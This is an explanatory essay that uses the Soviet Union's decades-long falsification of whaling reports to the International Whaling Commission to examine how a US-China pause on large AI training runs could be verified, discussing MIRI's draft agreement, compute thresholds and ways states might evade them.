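# Lessons from secretly broken whaling bans for verifying a pause on AI training

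## The Soviet whaling fraud and proposals to pause AI training

From 1948, the Soviet Union secretly ran an illegal whaling campaign while it was a member of the international commission that made the rules. It killed about 180,000 more whales than it reported, and the other members had no proof until 1993, when a Russian biologist disclosed the fraud. This was covert defection, which means secretly breaking an agreement while remaining a member and claiming to comply.

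Verification of a training pause would also have to deal with secret violations. A training pause is an agreement between states to stop training AI models above a set size or capability. No such agreement is in force, so nobody can study how one fails. The whaling fraud can be studied, and much of the evidence for it comes from the Soviet Union's own files.

### The 1946 convention and its reliance on self-reporting

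Fifteen governments, including the Soviet Union's, signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington. It took effect in November 1948 and still governs whaling. According to its preamble, protecting whale stocks would "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". The convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), in which each member government has one vote. The working rules are in an annex called the Schedule, which members can amend by a three-fourths majority.

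The first Schedule banned the killing of calves and mothers with calves. It also banned the killing of gray and right whales, except for local consumption by aboriginal people, and set minimum lengths for five other species. In the Antarctic, it limited baleen whaling by factory ships, large vessels that process whales at sea, to a season from mid-December to 1 April, and capped their combined catch at 16,000 blue whale units (BWU). One BWU equaled one blue whale, 2 fin whales, 2.5 humpback whales or 6 sei whales.

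Nearly everything the IWC knew about compliance came from the governments it was supposed to regulate. Each government reported its fleets' catches to a statistics bureau in Sandefjord, Norway, giving the number of whales killed, their species, sex and length, and where they were killed. Antarctic totals were due within two days of the end of each week and determined when hunting had to stop. Every factory ship carried at least two national inspectors, but the ship's own government appointed and paid them. That government also prosecuted offenders and reported the offenses to the IWC. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham 2014) adds that the convention had no procedure for one member to report another's violations. This history of the fraud draws on IWC records, formerly secret Soviet industry reports and interviews with former whalers and scientists.

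A member could lawfully exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days. The Soviet Union did this several times, objecting to lower catch limits and to protection for blue whales, but it also cheated.

### How the fraud grew and ended

The Soviet Union came late to modern whaling. It had one small factory ship before World War II and received a German one, renamed *Slava*, as a reparation in 1946. It began falsifying its reports in 1948. The hidden catch stayed fairly small until 1959, when the country started adding factory fleets (each a factory ship and the catcher boats that supplied it), with five new ones within five years. In the 1961–62 Antarctic season, it reported 18.5% of all whales killed but actually took 28%.

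Ivashchenko and Clapham trace the fraud to the planned economy. State planners set production targets without regard to how many whales were left. Whalers who met the targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of salary, and one year's catch often became the next year's target. Fleets could not meet these targets lawfully. In 1966, inspectors aboard the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet recorded that 73.1% of its catch broke the rules, yet the fleet still missed its target.

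Most of the cheating stopped in 1972, when foreign observers joined the fleets, though some falsification went on for a few more years. Soviet whaling ended in 1987. The fraud was disclosed only after the Cold War, when Aleksey Yablokov described the campaign to 1,500 marine mammal scientists in 1993. The foreword to Berzin's memoir *The Truth About Soviet Whaling* likens this disclosure to "a national confession". The detection lag, the time from the start of a violation until other parties can prove it, was 45 years.

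### The totals, and why they vary

Ivashchenko and Clapham (2014) put the total Soviet catch at 534,119 whales, of which 178,726 were not reported to the IWC. Other publications give slightly different numbers, partly because researchers kept correcting the North Pacific record. *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) had only provisional data for that ocean, assumed at least 30,000 illegal kills there, and arrived at roughly 180,000 worldwide. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* (2013), by the same three researchers, used newly discovered industry reports to lower the North Pacific figure to 26,168 unreported kills, including an estimate for sperm whales in years without true data. The 2014 total uses that revision, but a table in the same article uses an older North Pacific count, and its unreported kills add up to 177,130.

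The totals are also net figures. Soviet officials over-reported some species, sometimes to hide illegal kills of others, and each nonexistent whale they reported cancels out a real one in the totals. The figures below are selected from the 2014 table.

| Species and region | Reported to the IWC | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
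| Blue and pygmy blue, Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Sei, North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 |

The table shows about 190,000 hidden kills among the species that Soviet officials under-reported. Subtracting roughly 13,000 whales of other species that were reported but never killed gives the net figure of 177,130. Many other whales were reported with a false sex or length, and neither figure includes those violations.

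### Which bans the Soviet Union broke

Soviet fleets broke species bans, quotas, seasons and size limits. The IWC fully protected humpbacks throughout the Southern Hemisphere in 1963, but in the 1964–65 season four Soviet fleets in the Antarctic killed 4,489 of them, along with 1,018 blue and 350 right whales, which were also protected by then. The Soviet Union had accepted a 20% share of the Antarctic limit for 1962–63 but took almost 34%. Sidney Holt, a scientist who advised the IWC, recalled that members often talked about Soviet factory ships hunting before the season opened and after it closed. Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, found that Soviet fleets killed 12,578 female sperm whales in the North Pacific in 1968 and 1969, and that only 6.6% of them reached the legal minimum length of 11.6 meters.

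The best-known whaling ban came later and played little part in this. In 1982 the IWC voted, by 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit to zero. IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, a page from its older website, describes the decision as a "pause", effective from the 1985/86 season for whaling on the open sea and the 1986 season for coastal whaling. The Soviet Union had no need to break the zero limit in secret because it was not bound by it. According to the treaty record of the *Amendments To The Schedule*, it objected in time, as did Japan, Norway and Peru, and the limit still does not bind Russia.

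The evidence of falsification after the moratorium began concerns Japan. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite papers by a Japanese scientist and a former whaling station manager on false catch figures from coastal stations, including figures for Bryde's whales taken after 1986. Japan's objection to the moratorium covered coastal hunting of that species until October 1987, so some of those whales may have been caught lawfully, although misreporting them was still unlawful.

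The moratorium is also relevant to the idea of agreeing to stop first and settling the inspection rules afterwards. The IWC decided not to lift the moratorium until an inspection and observation scheme was in place, and a working group began work on the scheme in 1994. Members disagreed about observer coverage, DNA registers, market checks and costs, and in 2006 the group declared an impasse. Mongabay's *global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) noted that the moratorium turned 40 in January 2026. It is still in place, though Norway hunts commercially under an objection and Iceland under a reservation, and Japan left the convention in 2019.

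### What a training pause would forbid

Developers train an AI model by running vast amounts of data through it to set its internal parameters. This takes compute, the processing power of specialized chips. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it needs. A training pause would ban new runs above a certain size, but people could still use existing models.

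That permission makes violations hard to detect, as they were in whaling. A factory ship could process a lawful fin whale and a protected humpback on the same deck, and a data center can answer customers' questions and train a forbidden model on the same chips. Outsiders who can see that the data center is busy still cannot tell whether it is breaking the agreement.

States would want proof that others had stopped, because a state that paused alone would fall behind its rivals. In the most detailed draft agreement so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before another developer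 caught up. A state would be more tempted to cheat secretly than to withdraw, because withdrawing would also release its rivals from the agreement. At meetings in Norway in 1960, whaling companies and officials accused the Soviet Union of this strategy, saying it voted for strict limits because it treated them as restrictions on its competitors.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their reason is the risk of human extinction. They accept that experts disagree about how large that risk is, but think even a 10% chance would justify a halt.

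The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states join, some of them under pressure such as sanctions. The core of the draft is a pair of thresholds:

- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would be free of both.

The upper threshold is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so repeating that run would break the agreement.

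To verify the pause, coalition members would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and check what the chips are doing, at first through inspectors with continuing physical access. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would also continue gathering intelligence about each other, which the draft supports. Unlike the whaling convention, which relied on members trusting one another's paperwork, the draft is designed for parties that do not trust each other.

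Hardware checks cannot catch everything, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research, which is harder to inspect than a building full of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would also mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information through the inspections. They say the political will for it does not yet exist.

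### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A is closer to a managed slowdown than to a halt. Readers discussing the announcement describe a world in which data centers keep growing while governments hold back algorithmic progress. MIRI's draft would cap training outright. The scenario also includes a stricter option, Plan S, which a co-author said in the same discussion "might even be better than Plan A".

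In one exchange there, a critic of Plan A wanted to stop researchers from publishing advances, and suggested posting Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another reader replied that both governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than any outsider has. If a very efficient training method turned up, both would know of it, and either could use it without the other finding out. Nobody in the exchange had a good answer. The same problem applies to MIRI's draft, because counting chips protects the parties only while dangerous training needs many chips.

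### Where US-China talks stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China are discussing AI risk but have not agreed to any limits on training. At a Beijing summit in May, they decided to open a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September they set up a channel for incidents and a standing dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in the words of a White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

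Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports to China. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

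Earlier in the month Bessent had said he expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow development. Like the whaling convention's rule on infractions, the incident channel relies on each government to report its own problems. That may be enough to avoid misunderstandings, but it would not be enough to verify a pause.

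### What one case can and cannot show

The Soviet fraud shows that a major power can cheat for decades inside a treaty with mandatory reports, inspectors on every factory ship and annual meetings. Anyone who offers similar arrangements as sufficient evidence of compliance with a training pause has to explain why they would work better this time. The many surviving internal records also show how the deception worked from season to season, which is more useful for designing verification than knowing only that it happened.

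The Soviet whaling fraud cannot show how often states cheat. Historians know its scale because the Soviet Union collapsed and its archives opened, and they cannot study frauds that stayed secret. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that some cheating will occur wherever there is an opportunity and no effective monitoring, citing Japanese whaling and illegal tuna fishing as support. Those cases were also discovered, so they have the same selection bias. The conclusion is still a sensible assumption when designing inspections, but it is not an estimate of how likely a given government is to break a given pause.

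Some differences between whaling and AI make a pause look easier to verify. Whalers worked on the open ocean, far from witnesses, whereas frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain. Governments would also probably spend far more on monitoring a rival's AI program than they ever spent on monitoring its whaling. But the harm could happen much faster, which makes a pause look harder to verify. The Soviet Union did its damage gradually over a quarter of a century, and inspectors who caught the fraud in 1960 could still have saved most of the humpbacks. A single forbidden training run might finish in months, and the trained model would still exist after inspectors found out.

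## Choosing limits that inspectors can check

Negotiators have to decide what to count before anyone can verify a limit. Whaling rules restricted several things, and outsiders could check some of them far more easily than others. A rival crew could see from a distance that a factory ship was hunting out of season, and Ivashchenko and Clapham report that such sightings prompted most of the early suspicions about the Soviet fleets. Checking a whale's species or length usually required being on board. Separately, the Antarctic catch limit would not have protected the rarer species even if every fleet had obeyed it.

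### The blue whale unit

The blue whale unit (BWU) was introduced in 1931 to limit the production of whale oil, and its ratios reflected how much oil each species yielded. A limit of 100 BWU allowed 100 blue whales, 200 fin whales, 250 humpbacks, 600 sei whales, or any mixture that added up to 100. That suited the oil market, but a fleet could stay within its limit while destroying a species. A crew that met one of the last blue whales in an area had good reason to shoot it, since it yielded as much oil as six sei whales.

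A total in blue whale units (BWU) didn't show which species a fleet had killed. An internal Soviet report on the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet's 1961–62 catch listed 131 blue, 796 fin, 2,176 humpback and 646 sei whales, which comes to about 1,507 BWU. A fleet that killed only 3,014 fin whales would have had the same total. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet also killed 1,274 sperm whales and 23 right whales, which the unit left out. Humpbacks made up 43% of all the whales it killed, although the IWC had by then closed most of its Antarctic areas or seasons to humpback hunting.

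Separate limits for each species would have needed no new paperwork, because catch reports already listed species. The preamble of the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* described the over-fishing of "one species of whale after another". Members began discussing species limits in 1956, but Norway and the Netherlands strongly opposed them. In 1969 the IWC's scientists repeated their advice to set limits by species, and the members responded only that they should keep "a watchful eye on the situation".

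The IWC finally agreed to species limits for the North Pacific in 1971 and for the Antarctic in 1972. Sidney Holt remarked that the argument was won "when there were hardly any 'BWUs' left in the ocean". According to a compendium by the Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency, the Antarctic change replaced the 1971–72 limit of 2,300 BWU with 1972–73 limits of 1,950 fin whales, 5,000 sei and Bryde's whales combined, and 5,000 minke whales. Under the old limit, fleets could lawfully have killed 4,600 fin whales.

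Species limits alone would not have stopped the Soviet fraud, since Soviet fleets also ignored outright bans on killing particular species. A limit on whaling capacity might have done more, because factory ships were hard to hide. The Soviet Union had agreed to take no more than 3,000 BWU a year in the three seasons from 1959–60, yet in that time it went from two Antarctic fleets to four, even though two could easily have caught its whole share. By the late 1960s it was sending three large fleets to the Antarctic for a share of less than 1,000 BWU, and in 1968–69 they took 2,674. Ivashchenko and Clapham found no official IWC discussion in the early 1960s of the mismatch between the Soviet fleets and their quota. Other members may have assumed that Soviet whaling was simply unprofitable.

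### Objections and scientific permits

Members could also avoid the limits lawfully by objecting under the 90-day procedure, and even those that reported honestly often did so. When the IWC tried to cut the Antarctic limit to 14,500 BWU in the mid-1950s, seven countries objected. The Soviet government was already falsifying its catches when its delegation said it was surprised at the objections.

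Members could also leave, as Norway and the Netherlands did for a few years around 1960 during a dispute over national shares of the catch. With no agreed limit in force, each whaling country set its own, and the total catch for 1959–60 reached 15,512 blue whale units.

The other way out of the limits was Article VIII of the convention, which allowed whaling for scientific research under special permits, exempt from all quotas and other restrictions. The Soviet Union often used such permits in the Antarctic, but none of that whaling led to a scientific publication. Japan has killed thousands of whales under special permits since 1987. Ivashchenko and Clapham see these catches as a way around the moratorium, and cite a 2014 judgment of the International Court of Justice in support.

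These exits weakened the rules and also made inspection harder. An inspector who counts whales still can't tell whether a hunt is really for research. Japan began its permit whaling 27 years before the court's judgment. An AI agreement would have the same problem wherever a rule depended on the purpose of a training run.

### Limits on training runs and chips

Negotiators sometimes leave an activity out of a ban because they cannot check it. Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were difficult to detect. For AI, negotiators could limit the FLOP used in each training run, the size of chip clusters, the supply of chips, or research into better methods, and the MIRI draft limits all four.

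The case for limiting FLOP is that it is a number and the limit applies before a dangerous model exists. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) considered triggering a pause when tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities, but rejected this because tests cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but found them too complex and variable for a clear trigger. They acknowledge that FLOP measures danger only indirectly. FLOP shares some of the BWU's weakness, since two training runs of equal size can produce models of very different ability.

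Some definitions in the MIRI draft are meant to prevent miscounting. Developers could not lower their count by using less precise arithmetic, because the draft counts the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. The draft also sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model, including any model that predates the agreement. Without it, a developer could keep improving a model that had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train.

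Inspectors cannot see FLOP directly, but they can count chips and calculate how much computation those chips could have done. The draft therefore makes owners register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The rule uses total processing power because no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

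A cluster of 16 H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. It would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at that speed, and about four years at a more realistic 50% of it. The cluster rule therefore makes the largest violations very slow, but it gives less protection against smaller ones. At 50% speed, the same unregistered cluster could pass the 10^22 threshold for monitoring in about two weeks and the 10^23 limit on further training in about five months.

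Chips are also the closest equivalent to factory ships, since they are physical objects that inspectors can count. One company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Under the draft, new chips would be tracked, and the two leading governments could cap annual production so that no member could stockpile chips and then withdraw. Chips that owners hid before the agreement are a harder problem.

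### Many small sites

The definition of a cluster in MIRI's draft covers chips in one place, chips with fast connections between them, and chips that work together over any network. The draft therefore already banned training across many small sites, but in April 2026 MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* pointed out that this ban would be hard to enforce. Each site could be below the registration threshold, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. Soviet officials gave a similar excuse when their fleets arrived in the Antarctic early or left late, saying the ships had stopped in the tropics to train harpooners.

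The draft assumed that slow internet connections would make distributed training impractical. To test this, a MIRI researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to estimate how well such training would work at larger scales. The proposed remedy adds a memory threshold, so owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some sites could then hold fewer chips before their owners had to register them.

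MIRI estimates that this change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. These figures are extrapolations, because nobody has publicly attempted distributed training at that scale. Each small site would still be as hard to recognize as before. The main benefit is that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, which would give whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more chances to expose it.

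MIRI closed this loophole within five months of publishing its draft, whereas the IWC took about 15 years to drop the BWU. But no government had signed MIRI's draft, so nobody had an interest in keeping the loophole open. Once a treaty is signed, a state that benefits from a loophole could defend it, as Norway and the Netherlands defended the BWU.

### Runs split into pieces

A developer could also split one large run into smaller jobs that each stay under the limit. A hundred jobs of 10^22 FLOP add up to 10^24 FLOP. Banks face the same problem when customers break up a large transfer to avoid reporting rules. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) covers three versions of the tactic: running the jobs one after another, running them in parallel, and disguising training as another kind of work.

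The method has two steps. First, cloud companies check each job against thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. They classify a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as possible training if it exceeds one or two. The threshold for total operations is about a hundred times lower than the legal limit, so that the pieces of a larger run still show up. Second, the companies add up each customer's suspicious jobs, including parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the sum is too large or the combined work too fast, inspectors take a closer look.

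Disguise does not help much against this method, because fake activity can only add to the operations and data traffic that the companies measure. The one case in which Seferis and Fist say the method would fail is if the parts of a model could train almost independently, with little data traffic between them. Experiments they cite cut this traffic about 500-fold, but with small models on only four servers. Seferis and Fist aim to make secret training take three years or more, by which time other developers would have moved ahead, but they do not claim to make it impossible.

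Their case rests on reasoning about the available measurements rather than a trial with real frontier workloads. It also assumes that there are fewer than ten capable cloud companies, all of which know their customers and share records. Those assumptions are reasonable for catching a lawbreaking private company but much weaker when the violator is a government, which could order a domestic cloud company to falsify its records or could own the data center itself. The Soviet state was in that position, since it owned the whaling fleets and employed the inspectors.

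### Why a fixed limit loosens over time

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. If that continued, a regulator who wanted to hold ability constant would have to tighten both main limits every year:

| Years after the agreement | Training limit (FLOP) | Largest unregistered cluster (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
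| 0 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |

After three years, owners would have to register even a single H100. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to matter, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by one estimate, or about two years of average progress. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute and make the limits irrelevant.

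An unchanged whaling limit also became looser in effect, because the same quota did more damage as whales became scarcer. In 1954 the IWC's scientists recommended cutting the limit from 15,500 to 14,500 BWU, but members did not agree even to a cut of 500. The limit did not fall to 9,000 until 1963–64.

The MIRI draft would allow faster changes. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could immediately alter the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could therefore block a lasting reduction. This resembles a whaling state's power to exempt itself from a reduction, except that a single veto would keep the looser limit in place for everyone.

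Regulators would also need to know how far to lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before. That works only if the panel sees the most efficient models, and a state with a secret method would have no reason to reveal it. The IWC once made a rule worse by relying on false data. The Soviets reported many illegally killed female sperm whales as males, so IWC members believed whalers were killing too many males. The IWC lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 meters to encourage hunting of smaller females, which Soviet whalers had already severely depleted.

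### Limits on research

The MIRI draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow this loosening. They cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with distributed training and more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and an unknown technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

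Small experiments would escape that check. MIRI researchers examined past improvements in AI algorithms and found that about two-thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP in their experiments. The draft's chip rules would have stopped only around a third of that work. Some ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large models, so developers without enough hidden chips would still risk detection when they tried them at scale.

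MIRI also hoped to watch the researchers. Its staff noted that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical workers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. One MIRI staff member guessed that progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its current pace if the top 500 people stopped. Governments could interview a group this small, place auditors with their employers and protect whistleblowers among them.

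This plan assumed that people do the research, and that assumption is weakening. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that just running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. But they noted that some large technology companies already credited AI with writing a substantial share of their code, and that independent forecasters' median dates for AI automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. They warned that once AI does the research, it might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

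Watching human researchers would still slow a secret project because their work still matters, but it would miss the growing share of research that AI does. Governments can interview a scientist or notice that one has disappeared from public life, whereas a developer can copy an AI model without anyone noticing. Faster research would also shorten the schedule in the table above, which assumes the historical rate of progress.

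AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so inspectors might be able to detect large-scale research in registered data centers. They would have to distinguish forbidden research from the ordinary use of existing models, which the agreement permits. That is harder than distinguishing use from training, and Scher and colleagues warn that such checks might become impossible if models advance much further before an agreement. A pause that began now would need to limit what existing models may do, as well as limiting new ones.

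### Exemptions for safety and national security

The MIRI draft has no equivalent of the 90-day objection. A member that disliked a rule would have to veto it, if it had that power, or withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to cooperate with steps to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. This is much stricter than the whaling convention, but a state determined to leave could still refuse to cooperate. The other members would then have to decide whether to use sanctions or force.

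The technical body could authorize special training runs, such as those for narrow safety or medical purposes. These exemptions resemble scientific whaling and carry a similar risk, because a better understanding of how models work can also help developers build stronger ones. But whaling governments issued permits to their own whalers, whereas under the MIRI draft an international body would decide. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Under the draft, any unauthorized training above the limits is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would have to prove only the size of the run and the lack of permission, not the developer's intent.

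The provision for national security is riskier. Militaries and intelligence agencies may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to their data centers, so the draft allows sensitive sites to have less physical inspection and more automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues say this would make the agreement acceptable, but that inspectors must still be able to rule out dangerous work at these sites. They also say current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that would let owners bypass it. Until that technology improves, inspection would be weakest at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project. Negotiators could reduce the risk by requiring the chips at such sites to stay switched off, or by allowing too few chips there for a large training run.

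## How a government falsifies its own reports

The Soviet government had agreed with the other members of the IWC to limit what its whaling fleets killed, but it also gave them production targets that they could often reach only by ignoring the limits. The fleets pursued the targets, and officials rewrote the catch figures so that the country could stay in the convention.

### Targets and bonuses

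Soviet planners set production targets for each month, each year and each five-year period. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting a target and 60% for beating it by a fifth. The fleets calculated bonuses monthly, so a crew that had a very good January had no reason to slow down in February. Captains who fell short risked demotion, and workers with poor ratings lost their unusually well-paid jobs the next season. Ivashchenko and colleagues found production reports that named the boats and harpooners at fault.

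A fleet that beat its production target could face a higher one the next year. For 1961–62 the Ministry of Fisheries told the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet to produce 128,500 tons, and it produced about 141,900. The ministry set the next target at 138,150 tons, and the fleet beat that too. Hunting in the North Pacific had gone especially well, so the ministry doubled the fleet's target there. It did not raise targets this steeply every year. By 1967, scientists on two North Pacific fleets were writing that the industry had to cut its targets because whales had become so scarce.

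Political anniversaries added to the pressure. In 1967, the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution, Moscow pressed the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet to catch more baleen whales, which supplied meat for people. This group includes fin, humpback and right whales. The fleet could not find enough elsewhere, so in September it went to the Okhotsk Sea and killed 126 right whales, a species the convention had protected from the start.

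The ministry measured output by the weight of whole whales, as it did with fish, even though crews threw away much of each one. If a carcass arrived rotten, the crew could measure it, push it overboard and still count its full weight. Berzin, who ran whale research at a fisheries institute in Vladivostok, saw the same thinking in other industries. He describes a factory worker making metal shavings on purpose because the plan included a quota for waste.

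### The 1966 season of the *Dalniy Vostok*

In 1966 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet killed 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them illegally, and still missed its target. Its inspectors blamed the shortfall on bad weather, a lack of baleen whales south of the Aleutian Islands and the large number of undersized sperm whales. In their report, which Ivashchenko and Clapham quote, the inspectors wrote that the fleet allowed every departure from the rules because lawful catches alone "would not guarantee fulfillment of the targets".

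Only 1,615 of the whales the fleet caught, about a quarter, were legal. An honest report to the IWC would therefore have shown that the Soviet plan for the North Pacific depended on breaking the convention.

Officials in Moscow knew this years before 1966. At a whaling meeting there in September 1961, they saw figures showing that 60% of the whales killed by Soviet fleets in the Antarctic violated the rules. Scientists on the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* repeated the figure in a secret report that estimated how much of the catch the country would lose if foreign observers came aboard.

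### From the true record to the false one

The false reports started from accurate records. For every whale, the crew of the catcher boat filled in the front of a form called a whale passport with the species and the time and place of the kill. On the factory ship, usually a scientist filled in the back with the whale's sex, length and condition. A seaman kept a separate journal on the processing deck, and the scientists kept their own. Because all these records were secret, the crews recorded illegal catches without disguising them.

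Two people did most of the editing. One was the national inspector, who earned the same bonuses as the crew. The other was an officer called the Engineer of Whaling, who plotted each day's catches on a map. Ivashchenko and colleagues pieced together the process from interviews and reports:

1. Every day or week during the season, the two men "cleaned" the data. They deleted protected whales or replaced them with fin, sei or minke whales, which the fleets could usually hunt lawfully. They also deleted calves, nursing mothers and whales killed in closed areas or seasons.
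2. They deleted whales that were far too small. If a whale was only slightly too short, they sometimes added half a meter or a meter to its length. Production figures were based on length, so they sometimes shortened larger whales to compensate.
3. At the end of the season they edited the whole catch again, sometimes with help from the fleet's scientists. They left in a few violations to make the data look more realistic.
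4. The Ministry of Fisheries in Moscow coordinated the figures from all the fleets and sent them to the statistics bureau in Norway.

The witnesses disagree about how the false figures reached the bureau. One former inspector recalled that fleets sometimes sent them directly, while others said everything went through Moscow. Ivashchenko and colleagues think the second account is more likely, because someone had to keep the combined reported total within the Soviet quota.

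The table shows the result for one year in the North Pacific, using figures from *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*.

| Species | Rule in 1967 | Reported to the IWC | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Protected | 0 | 94 |
| Humpback | Protected | 0 | 106 |
| Right | Protected | 0 | 134 |
| Sperm | Legal above a minimum length | 9,431 | 12,408 |
| Fin | Legal within limits | 1,188 | 818 |
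| Sei | Legal within limits | 1,994 | 986 |

The real differences were probably larger, because the last column uses official figures for the fleets whose true figures are missing, including the *Slava*. The researchers estimate that the *Slava* fleet alone killed about 1,600 more sperm whales than it reported that year.

Soviet officials reported 1,378 fin and sei whales that no one had killed, mainly to account for the oil and meat from protected species. The invented whales far outnumbered the 334 blue, humpback and right whales in the table, perhaps because one large whale yields as much as several small ones. The historian Kurkpatrick Dorsey has suggested another motive for exaggerating the catch during an Antarctic season. The fleets would seem to reach the shared limit sooner, the bureau would stop the hunt, and Soviet whalers could carry on alone. Ivashchenko and Clapham made a quick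 check of the catch data and did not find enough over-reporting for this to work.

### False figures inside the secret system

Some fleets also falsified reports that no foreigner would see. For the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet's 1967 season, the scientists and inspectors counted 132 right, 124 gray, 43 blue and 36 humpback whales. The fleet's secret production report left out the right, gray and blue whales and listed 267 humpbacks. That report can't have been meant for the IWC, because humpbacks were protected too.

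The inspectors complained in writing at the time that the official records would list a blue whale as a fin whale and a right whale as two humpbacks. Before the inspectors came aboard that season, the ship's managers had also been recording several undersized whales as a smaller number of legal ones.

Nobody has fully explained why a fleet would falsify secret reports. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* suggests that managers may have wanted the reported average size of sperm whales to match the figure planners had used to set the target. The archives contain conflicting reports of the same season. The researchers treat the scientists' and inspectors' figures as the true ones, because people who had worked with the fleets told them to. Where only a production report survives, they have to use it, so some of the corrected totals may still be too low.

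### Conflicting orders and small fines

In 1968 the ministry ordered the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet both to obey the whaling rules and to break them. Early in the season the fleet found mostly undersized sperm whales, and the inspectors banned hunting them. After repeated requests to Moscow, Sergey Studenetskiy, a vice-minister of fisheries, sent a coded telegram suggesting that the inspectors work with the fleet's commanders and do everything necessary to meet the target. By 23 May the fleet had begun what the inspectors called "large-scale extermination of undersized whales".

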